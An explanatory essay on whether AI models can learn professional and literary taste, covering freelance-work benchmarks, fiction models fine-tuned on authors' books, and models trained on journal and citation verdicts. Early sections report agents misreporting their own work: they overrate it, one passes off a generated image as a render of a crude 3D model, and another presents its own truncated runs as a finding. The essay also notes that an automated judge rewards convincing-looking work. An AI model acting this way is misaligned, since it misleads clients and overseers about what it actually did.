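In autumn 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 that freelancers had earned from the full set, according to Scale AI. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2026 results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The researchers had also given agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would until the first had fixed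 it. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic probably accounts for part of the rise.

In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's design looked far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a jeweller would not have accepted the design. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good because it came from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

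That picture could fool an AI judge as well as a hurried client. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far more projects than humans did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A developer could therefore use such a judge to compare models, but using it as a reward would train the next model to produce work that merely looks convincing.

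In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so neither score can represent professional work as a whole. Taste explains only part of the gap. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index requires them to operate design software, which they do badly. Brand and Burnham also suspected that the early set-up had held the models back.

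Epoch AI ran a smaller test using tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the rubrics. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models it tested. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but still produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer drew a clean and simple one. In general, the models did well when the task was clearly defined and worse when they had to infer a standard from examples.

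A month later, Hong (2026) tested two newer models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had advertised Astra and the smaller Sol under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Both the test result and OpenAI's claim could be right, since matching the usual quality of an industry is easier than satisfying one particular employer. Epoch is also a small research organisation whose staff wrote the tasks and set the standard, so its results may not apply to offices where the work is more routine.

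Other experienced users are more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to make something that would amaze his readers. He thought the video it made on its first attempt was about as good as a human expert's and showed judgement as well as skill. He still found areas where AI falls well behind people, but says the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come down to simple errors.

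### What experts know but leave out of a rubric

Anyone writing a rubric faces Mollick's difficulty. An expert can easily write a criterion for a wrong total or a missing delivery date. Once models stop making such mistakes, the remaining criteria have to cover things like whether a chart is too crowded, and the expert may recognise a crowded chart without being able to say how much detail is too much.

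Some of this knowledge seems tacit only because nobody has had a reason to write it down. If Epoch's designer were shown Fable 5.1's chart, they could probably say which labels to remove, and might then add a rule that each chart should make one point. Each new failure gives an expert something specific to react to, so rubrics can improve over time.

The rules will not cover everything, though. A designer sometimes puts two points in one chart so that readers can compare them, and a model trained strictly on the rule would separate them. The rubric can include more exceptions, but each one makes it longer and adds a decision that the grading model could get wrong. Over-optimisation is a danger here too, because a model can learn to satisfy each criterion in the most literal way.

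Graders can compare work without written rules, but OpenAI also asked GDPval's graders to justify their choices. Their explanations revealed that GPT-5 was losing on formatting, which a list of wins and losses would not have shown. A developer could use explained comparisons to find what the rubric lacks, and keep some unexplained ones to capture judgments the graders cannot put into words.

Both methods leave out whatever the grader did not know. GDPval's graders had the request and the files, but did not know the client. A lawyer who has worked with a company for ten years knows that its chief executive reads only the first paragraph, so she puts the bad news there. A stranger might well mark the memo down for opening with it.

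### How long will developers pay for it?

Once models can do a task reliably, developers have little reason to pay experts to grade it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

Buyers have moved on to harder work. GDPx leaves out industries such as government and real estate, which GDPval had included. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks in those industries are already not worth the price of the best models, and that a test should focus on the fields where those models matter most. As a result, a chip designer gets new offers of work, but an estate agent who earned extra money by writing tasks may stop getting them, even if total spending on experts is still growing.

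Some demand for professional judgement should last longer. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge was accurate for the models its makers had adjusted it on but failed on later ones, so developers will probably need people to check their graders each time models change. Tax rules and medical guidelines also change, and a rubric based on last year's advice would train a model to give outdated advice. Checking graders and updating rubrics both require professionals whose judgement is current, and most keep it current by practising.

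But few people do this work. OpenAI used as few as five professionals for some GDPval occupations, and a single rubric can be reused to grade a model's attempts until the standard changes. Even Mercor's payments in late 2025 were equivalent to only about 2,200 full-time jobs, while millions of people work in law, finance and medicine. If models learn enough from these experts to make most checking unnecessary, paid grading could replace only a small part of the work that other professionals lose.

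## Literary fiction: models trained on authors' complete works

A published novel records thousands of its author's judgements about which word to use, what to leave out and when to end a scene. Authors rarely explain these choices, but a developer can train a model on the finished books without the explanations. Fiction is therefore a good test of how much taste a model can pick up from imitation, without rubrics or paid graders.

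In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how well AI models and trained writers imitate literary writing. They had in mind American copyright cases, in which courts deciding whether AI companies may copy books for training must consider whether the copying harms the market for those books.

### The contest

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Several have since signed contracts with major publishers. Each passage they wrote had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which they wrote their own version in the author's style. They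 earned $75 per passage and could take as long as they liked. Three writers imitated each author.

Models did the same task in two ways. In the first, the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received only a prompt containing the writers' instructions and samples.

In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books and cut them into passages of 250–650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers trained the copy to produce the passage from that description. This is imitation learning, with the author's prose as the example answer. The researchers excluded the passage used in the contest from the training data.

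Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain served as general readers. They chose which passage was better written and, when shown the author's original, which was closer to it in style.

### The trained readers' reversal

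Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something happening are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then

odds ratio = (odds of choosing the AI passage) / (odds of choosing the human passage) = (p/(1 - p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. The ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds, so it can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI passage 70% of the time, its odds are 2.33 and the human passage's are 0.43, so the ratio is about 5.4. The table gives each ratio with the approximate share of choices that went to the AI.

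| Judgement | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained readers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Style, trained readers | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers strongly preferred the human writing to the prompted models' writing, but they narrowly preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to the human writing, choosing it 58% of the time (with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%). They favored the fine-tuned models much more clearly on style, so these models were better at sounding like the author than at writing well.

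Most of the fine-tuned passages were first attempts, but GPT-4o corrected their grammar and awkward phrasing, and the researchers generated a new passage in the rare cases where one left out required content or copied the original. The researchers tested only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, and compared each with three human passages.

The AI beat people imitating Han Kang or Atwood, which is easier than beating the novelists themselves. The researchers left the original authors' work out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper about the same MFA writers, acknowledges that they may not be very good mimics, and that paying people for a set task may not bring out their best work. The contest also gave these writers no chance to use the voices they had spent years developing.

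### What the two groups liked

Trained readers mostly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for prompted passages and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones. For general readers, it was only 0.08 and 0.12. As a group, general readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing to the human writing and clearly preferred the fine-tuned models', but they hardly agreed on which AI passages were better than the human ones.

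The readers also had to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences, were "so unbearably long". Trained readers wrote more and pointed to particular lines. Two of them, separately judging imitations of Annie Ernaux, objected that one passage explained the narrator's discomfort in an expensive restaurant too openly. Both preferred the other passage and singled out its remark that the narrator did not yet know what yogurt was.

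This suggests that trained taste in fiction is more than personal preference, and that readers can put some of it into words when they compare two passages. A developer who pooled both groups' labels would lose much of that taste, because general readers would outvote the trained ones. The same problem affects the study's finding that the fine-tuned model won most of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, since general readers cast seven of every eight votes.

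Clichés partly explain why the trained readers disliked the prompted passages. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less often trained readers chose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Together, the three features that the researchers measured accounted for only a quarter of the link, so most of what made the prompted passages both detectable and unappealing remains unidentified.

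Weeks later, the researchers told 21 of the writers which passages had come from AI. Several lost confidence in their own judgement. One worried that they had been reading mainly for readability and had chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". If so, even trained readers may judge a short passage without context less strictly than a manuscript.

### Did the books supply the style?

Doctoral students in English literature had helped describe each author's style and choose the 20 samples for the prompted models, so the prompt contained roughly what an expert could say about the style, plus examples. Trained readers still disliked the result. Training on the books brought out something that the description and samples had not, as one would expect if much of a style is tacit. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said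 that this difference between prompting and training had surprised him most.

It is less clear that the models learned the style from those books. Fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as prompting on average, but models trained on more text did no better than those trained on less, even though the training sets ranged from two books for Tony Tulathimutte to 22 for Haruki Murakami.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o had already been trained on the authors' work. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning can reactivate a model's memory of books from its original training, including books by other authors. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning weakened the polite, tidy manner that chatbots acquire in post-training. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) recalls that years ago she and a colleague fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on single authors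 and got recognisable imitations of writers as distinctive as Faulkner and Borges. She hypothesises that safety training and preference optimisation have since made models' fiction more cautious.

Training a model on one author and asking it to imitate another would help separate these explanations. If trained readers liked those passages just as much, fine-tuning would have improved quality mostly by removing the chatbot's habits. The authors supplied the style whether their books entered the model during fine-tuning or long before.

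Better models have not made prompting sufficient. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on imitating people who write reviews. By an automatic measure of similarity, the models' reviews came only partly close to the originals. The test used reviews rather than novels, and no readers judged the likeness, but the result is consistent with that of the contest.

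### Replications and objections

In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between human and AI versions of short passages. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI versions. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support, and it does fill one gap in their evidence, because the human passages were existing works rather than imitations written for a fee. But *AI or Humans?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that Claude had selected the human passages and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, points out that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and predicts that people will do better on longer ones for now.

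In a smaller study, *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a system learned writing skills from up to twenty novels and used them to write scripts for short dramas. Five readers preferred these scripts to ones the system wrote without the learned skills in 49 of 75 comparisons, and a professional screenwriter preferred them to the human originals in 9 of 15. Two of the five readers had co-written the paper, and the screenwriter's result could easily be luck. The study adds a little evidence that models can learn useful craft from novels, but hardly any that they now write better than professionals.

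All of the contest's readers judged blind, so the results don't show whether people would still like the writing if they knew its source. In an experiment with short stories, *Know Your Author* (2026) found that labelling the author as human or AI had no significant effect on ratings. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI 4.52, and unlabelled stories 4.37. The experiment had only about 250 readers, so it could have missed a modest penalty for the AI label.

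People who buy books may be less forgiving. *Don't Sleep on Readers*, a newsletter essay, recounts how a major press cancelled its edition of the self-published novel *Shy Girl* after ordinary readers complained online that AI had obviously helped to write it. These readers may have objected to AI on principle or noticed faults that build up only over a whole book. The general readers in the contest saw a few hundred words at a time, so they had little chance to notice such faults.

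### Whole books, new voices and what to write

Fine-tuning a model on an author's works and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, would cost a median of $81 per author. At the study's rates, the MFA writers would have charged $25,000. But Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the $81 excludes the human work of steering the model, joining the passages and editing them into a book.

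That person would also have to decide what happens. In the contest, the original author had already decided this, and the writers and models worked from a summary. The summary of a scene by Ottessa Moshfegh, for instance, states that the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks, that a falling woman resembles her lost friend, and that she feels admiration as well as grief. Much of the passage's power comes from those decisions. A novel assembled from 450-word passages would need more than 200 such summaries.

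The summaries would also have to fit together. Elkins argues that good plots depend on events that surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth is shocked to learn how badly she has misjudged Darcy, but Jane Austen has been planting clues about both him and his rival Wickham. A model that writes a novel in a single pass has to plant such clues before it has worked out the whole story. Outlines and repeated revision can help, and preliminary results from Elkins's laboratory suggest that the same model writes markedly different novels depending on how people prompt it and organise the work. Long fiction therefore seems to depend heavily on the process around the model, in which an editor or author can still exercise judgement.

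Amateurs can decide what a story is about. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including fan fiction, role-play and erotica, though heavy users accounted for much of it. The people generating this fiction choose the story, read it and ask for changes. If it replaced some published novels, readers would take over decisions that authors and editors now make, even if no model had learned to make them well. When users don't specify the plot, models tend to reuse plot elements, according to research summarised in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026).

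Somebody still has to write in a new style before a model can train on it. But trained readers praised the idiosyncratic narrator written by a model fine-tuned on just two books by Tulathimutte, so other people could begin to imitate a new author almost as soon as the author had found an audience.

Judge Chhabria, who ruled in a case authors brought against Meta, thought AI books were unlikely to take many sales from well-known writers, because readers look for those writers by name. He was more concerned that AI books would crowd out unknown writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that famous authors are threatened too, because readers like imitations of their work. A blind test cannot settle this, because it hides the author's name. Beginners don't have a well-known name to protect them, and if fewer of them can afford to keep writing, there will be fewer new styles for readers to enjoy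 or for models to learn.

### Learning from a critic's comments

Books show a model what an author finally chose. An editor's comments explain what is wrong with a draft, but no editor could read every story a model writes during reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) investigates how few comments might be enough.

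Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. In place of a human expert, they used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, to write detailed critiques of stories and score them out of 100. A second copy of Qwen3-8B learned to grade stories from these critiques, and the first copy then trained on its grades. To limit over-optimisation, the researchers periodically collected critiques of the newest stories and retrained the grader on them.

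For comparison, they trained the writer directly on Opus's scores, which took roughly 150,000 graded stories and raised the average score by 39 points. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper methods achieved.

| How the grader learned | Opus's critiques, approximately | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training, only Opus's grading instructions | None for training | 8% |
| Rubrics based on Opus's critiques | 3,000 | Up to 35% |
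| Fine-tuning on critiques | 7,500 | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 50,000 | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric after the first round barely helped, which further suggests that a list of criteria leaves out much of what a judge responds to. Written comments were far more useful than scores. A grader trained only on scores failed within 200 steps of each round, even with as much data as the largest version. A grader trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both.

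Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $7.50 per comparison. At that rate, 7,500 critiques would cost about $56,000, which a publisher could afford, and the work would occupy only a few editors. If the method worked as well with people, just a few professionals could supply the judgement behind an enormous number of stories.

The experiment does not test whether it would. Its expert was a model, Opus, and a novelist might not prefer the stories that Opus scored higher. Human editors also disagree with one another and get tired, so training on their feedback would probably take more critiques. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a model as the expert is a simplification, and they tried only one other task, planning AI safety research.

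Even with unlimited access to Opus's own scores, the writer's output lost variety when it trained for too long, so the researchers had to choose when to stop. A judge who scores each story separately has no reason to mark one down for resembling the others, unlike an editor choosing which books to publish.

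## Academic research: models trained on journals' and readers' verdicts

Journals, like book publishers, choose which work to publish, and every paper they accept carries the journal's name. Later papers then either cite it or ignore it. A developer can collect these verdicts almost for free, and they offer evidence about which research ideas are worth pursuing, a judgment that no program can check.

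### Predicting the journal from a pitch

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to read a short description of a study and predict the prestige of the journal that published it. They covered eight fields and sorted each field's journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, where two of them are experts, they sorted 19 journals themselves. In the other fields, they asked experts to nominate journals, then checked the nominations against citation figures and established rankings.

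A language model turned each paper into a pitch of 120–150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch describes a study of how recruiters react to applicants who list video gaming on their CVs. The training was plain imitation learning, in which the model read a pitch and learned to produce one word, the tier. The management models were trained on 4,479 pitches, and the smallest took about an hour to train on one chip.

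For the test, the researchers used papers published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management they also recruited 48 current journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers. The table shows how often each judge named the right tier for the 120 management pitches.

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| 11 leading general models of March 2026, average | 31.1% |
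| Junior researchers, average individual | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, average individual | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which affected 31 of the 120 pitches for the senior panel. That panel also produced few ratings. Each member judged about eight pitches, so each pitch received only about three senior ratings, compared with 21 junior ones. When Gong and colleagues cut the junior panel down to the senior panel's size, its majority was right only 36.1% of the time. A larger senior panel might therefore have done better than 41.6%, though it would have needed a large improvement to reach 59.2%.

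The senior judges hardly agreed on the exact tier, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.307 when disagreements between neighbouring tiers counted less than those between distant ones, so the judges shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Neither seniority, confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted which judges would be right. Low agreement is also normal in real peer review, where it was 0.17 in an earlier analysis of 48 studies.

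In the other seven fields, the best trained model was right most often in psychology (85.5% of the time), followed by economics (69.5%), communication (67.5%), sociology (65.5%), political science (58.5%), business and finance (55.5%) and public administration (55.0%). General models' accuracy mostly stayed near a third. The researchers had human panels only in management, so nobody knows how psychology editors would have compared.

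Much of the general models' weakness was in assigning pitches to tiers. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single one. When the researchers showed models two management pitches and asked which came from the better journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%. After training on the tiers, GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%. So the general models could already pick the better pitch fairly often, and much of what training added was information about where management scholars set the boundaries between tiers. The human judges did not take this paired test, in which their disagreement about those boundaries would have mattered less.

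### How a model can beat the people it learned from

Models trained on the decisions of editors and reviewers can predict those decisions better than editors can, partly because averaging removes some of the noise in individual judgements.

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two papers 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

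0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The panel is right 64.8% of the time, although no member is right more than 60% of the time. With 11 such judges, the figure rises to 75%, and with 101, to about 98%.

Imitation learning can produce the same effect without a vote. A model learns to match the mix of answers in its training data, so if reviewers put 60% of some kind of paper in the higher tier and 40% in the lower, it learns to give the two labels roughly those probabilities. If it then picked labels at random with those probabilities, it would be as inconsistent as the reviewers. If it always picks the more probable label, as Gong and colleagues' models do, it in effect returns the majority's verdict. It does not need many verdicts on the same paper, because it can pool verdicts on similar ones.

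Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence* and tested it on chess. They trained a model to predict the next move in games between players rated no higher than 1000, a modest amateur standard. The model played at a rating of around 1500 when they set its temperature low, which makes a model nearly always choose its most probable move. At the ordinary temperature, a model reproduces the mix of its teachers' choices, and they proved that it then cannot outperform the best teacher because its expected result is only the teachers' average. Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions in which an individual amateur is liable to blunder but most amateurs are not.

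A second model, trained on games by players rated up to 1300, also reached about 1500. A third, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third result to a lack of variety in the data, since a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes.

Chess also has an objective test of quality that journals lack. The model's rating came from games against a chess program, so it had to play better, not just agree with amateurs. Gong and colleagues' models were scored on how often they agreed with journals.

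### Shared errors do not cancel

According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model can outperform noisy experts in this way as long as their errors are uncorrelated. If three judges went to the same graduate school and always vote alike, their majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than any one of them. If they vote alike on half the papers and independently on the rest, the majority is right 62.4% of the time.

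A majority can even do worse than its members. For example, three judges might each be right about six of ten papers. If all three are right about the same four, and only one is right about each of the other six, the majority is right about only four. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority is never wrong more than twice as often as its average member.

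The most worrying errors in academic taste are those that most of a profession shares. Suppose reviewers tend to undervalue some unfamiliar kind of study, so that each has only a 40% chance of recognising a good one. A majority of three independent reviewers will recognise it 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Pooling verdicts cancels out individual quirks, but it also makes a shared prejudice almost certain to decide the outcome. A model trained on thousands of decisions would reject such papers more reliably than any one reviewer, probably with high confidence.

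Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit human reviewers' preference for incremental work over novel work, which earlier studies have documented. Their test could not detect this bias, because a model with the same bias as the journals scores higher.

### Learning from citations

Citations reflect the verdicts of readers, who may disagree with the journal. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers in China built 720,341 pairs of papers from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post their work. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and one led the other by at least eight citations and at least 30%. Physics papers made up 83% of the pairs.

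The team used these preference labels to train a judge model. Given two titles and abstracts, the model wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct prediction raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%.

GPT-5.4, with no such training, scored 81.6%. The trained judge got 11 more of the 1,000 test pairs right, which is well within the margin of error of about two percentage points. The trained judge did better in physics and mathematics and worse in computer science. The pairs were also fairly easy, since one paper in each had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. A small open model that matches a leading commercial one is useful to anyone who has to judge thousands of ideas cheaply. But the result also means that a general model had already learned most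 of this kind of judgement, and perhaps had read about the older papers that became famous.

Tong and colleagues guarded against that last problem by testing their judge on papers from 2025, after their training data ended. It scored 83.1%, compared with 71.7% for the same model before training. The improvement also held for papers that appeared after the underlying model's release, so it did not come just from memorizing which papers had done well.

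Gong and colleagues found that a model trained to reason before naming a tier was right only 40.3% of the time, far below models trained to name the tier directly. They take this as a sign that taste is hard to put into words. But Tong and colleagues' judge model reasons in words and does well, so the finding may apply only to naming tiers or to how Gong and colleagues set up the training. Neither team tried both methods on both tasks.

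### Who judged the new ideas?

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train a generator. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, the generator proposed several follow-up studies, and the judge compared each proposal with all the others. Each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so a proposal that beat five of seven others would receive a reward of 5/7.

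Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rather than scientists, decided by majority vote which of two proposals had more potential. They chose the trained generator's proposals over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers trained the generator with a judge that had never learned from citations, it still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the generator against a language model judge, and the judge's training on citations added the last 8.5 percentage points. The generator also won 54.2% of its comparisons with the three judging models, beating GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but losing to Gemini 3 Pro.

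A panel of three models is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model judges on questions with known answers. All nine were wrong about 51 of them, when independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

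effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of three judges is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind would never take the total past 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The correlation for research proposals could be higher or lower, but better models are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer.

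Tong and colleagues concede that the proposals may lack the potential their judges saw in them, since nobody has carried out the studies. A separate line of work tests models' research decisions against real results. Until somebody does that for these proposals, there is much better evidence that a model can learn to recognise papers scientists will cite than that it can come up with one.

### Are prestige and citations the same as quality?

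Gong et al. and Tong et al. use "scientific taste" in their titles, but their models predict journal tiers and citation counts. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because of poor execution, and a modest one can reach a leading journal through excellent data and writing, so Gong et al. do not expect any judge to reach 100% accuracy from ideas alone. They call the tier a proxy for a field's evaluation and do not treat it as a measure of merit.

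The models may also be able to infer a pitch's tier from its topic. In economics, the fair tier includes the *Journal of Economic History*, the *Journal of Population Economics* and the *European Journal of Health Economics*. A pitch about hospital costs probably belongs in a health economics journal however good it is. When the best economics model labelled a pitch fair, it was right 97% of the time. The exceptional and strong tiers contain more journals that publish on every topic, and the model recognised only 46% of the exceptional pitches. In psychology, where the models did best, the lowest tier includes journals devoted to religion, infancy and the Pacific Rim, while two of the four exceptional journals mainly publish reviews of existing research.

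Gong and colleagues reply that surface clues can't be enough, because untrained models scored close to chance. But only training could teach a model which topics go with which tier on the researchers' list. The researchers encountered this problem themselves when they tried a prompt that named lists of journals. General models then tended to match each pitch to a journal by subject and style, though they still scored below the trained models. Management is a fairer test than psychology or economics because its journals overlap more in subject. Even so, the GPT-4.1 model trained on management was right only 37.9% of the time in the other fields, so most of what it had learned was particular to management.

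The comparison with the editors was lopsided too. To test judgement of ideas, the researchers used pitches with no results and little about methods, although some mention the study's design. An editor deciding on a real submission reads the whole paper, and much of an editor's skill lies in seeing whether the data support the claim. The senior judges spent a median of 15 minutes on a survey of about eight pitches, or less than two minutes per pitch. The model was trained on thousands of labelled pitches, but the researchers mention no such practice for the editors. Editors who had studied a few hundred labelled pitches might have learned where the cutoffs between labels were.

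The 59.2% result shows that journals' decisions follow a pattern visible in the idea alone, and that the people who help make those decisions could not reproduce the pattern from a pitch. It doesn't show that a model could run a journal, but it should surprise anyone who believes that taste exists only in experienced individuals.

Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these influences by comparing papers linked to the same computer science professor, or papers closely matched in topic. Training still improved their judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The judge also predicted which of two submissions to a leading machine-learning conference had received better reviewer scores, with 88.5% accuracy. Those reviewers could not have known how many citations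 a paper would eventually get, so the judge had learned something beyond popularity. But reviewers and readers belong to the same community and can follow the same fashions.

Citations may also become less useful as evidence of human judgement. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a set of real papers, hid the signs of prestige, and allowed them to cite only a few. Models from different companies favoured the same papers, while experts who saw the same sets did not share a preference. Mixing several models removed less than half of the effect. The study covered only one topic. But if scientists let models choose their references, a judge trained on citations will increasingly learn the taste of earlier models and treat their agreement as the independent agreement of many readers.

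Journals could create the same loop by using such a model to screen submissions. Gong and colleagues propose a limited version, in which the model handles the cases it is surest of and people review the rest. A trained model was right 94.6% of the time on average on the most confident tenth of its predictions. However, every pitch in the test came from a paper that some journal on the list had accepted, whereas editors also receive papers that nobody will publish. Standards also change. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 called far too many of the recent pitches exceptional and was right 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer papers. Screening would therefore reduce the number of papers that people have to read, but the journal would still need new human decisions to retrain the model, including some on cases in which the model was already confident.

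### One researcher's taste

A scientist choosing a project may have good reasons to disagree with the field's average verdict, so that verdict is of limited use to them. Two studies from late 2026 tried to model individual researchers instead.

In October, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, worked with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. What differs from person to person is how much each criterion counts. Leaving aside some extra rules for special cases, the system predicts a choice between proposals A and B from

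preference for A = w1(a1 - b1) + w2(a2 - b2) + ... + w6(a6 - b6)

Here a and b are the scores of proposals A and B on a criterion, and w is the weight the researcher gives that criterion. Suppose A leads by 2 points on novelty, B leads by 2 on generality, and they are equal on everything else. A researcher with weights of 0.6 for novelty and 0.4 for generality gets a total of +0.4 and chooses A. One with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gets -0.8 and chooses B. The two researchers agree on every score but choose different proposals. Two of the seven researchers did make opposite choices on the same pairs.

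The system starts from weights meant to represent the field as a whole. Fan and colleagues had no human verdicts for setting these weights, so they used a panel of language models that could also see how each line of research had turned out. The system then adjusts the weights to fit 15 choices by an individual researcher. It scored 0.693 when predicting ten further choices by each researcher. A score of 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly, and choices made with more confidence count for more. GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 when given the 15 earlier choices in its prompt.

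But the starting weights alone scored 0.680. Personal adjustment added 0.013, or about one of the test's 70 choices. Either fifteen comparisons are too few to learn much about a person, or these seven people mostly shared their field's taste. Adjustment helped more for 50 simulated researchers based on real researchers' publication records, raising the score from 0.537 to 0.588.

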